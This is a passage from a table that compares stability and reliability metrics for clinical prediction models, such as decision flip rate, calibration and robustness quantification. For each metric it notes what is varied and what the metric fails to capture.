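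| Test-retest repeatability | Recording of the patient | Patient and model | No | Errors made on both recordings |
| Classification instability index | Training sample | Patient's data and training method | Only for training | Input noise; errors that all the models share |
| Decision flip rate | Training sample or random seed | Patient's data and training method | Only for training | Input noise; score changes on one side of the threshold |
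| Prediction interval width | Training sample or random seed | Patient's data and training method | Only for training | Whether the decision changes |
| Calibration | Nothing | Model and inputs | Yes | Flips near the threshold |
| Uncertainty estimates | Nothing, or random sampling of responses | Model and input | No | Confident errors; sensitivity to small changes |
| Expected change in class probability | Input, at random | Model | No | Whether the label changes |
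| Decision-aware instability, as Lee and colleagues tested it | Noise columns in training and test data | Original features and random seed | Only for training | How many labels changed |
| Robustness quantification | Assumed probability distribution | Input | Only for training | Input noise; how wrong the distribution really is |
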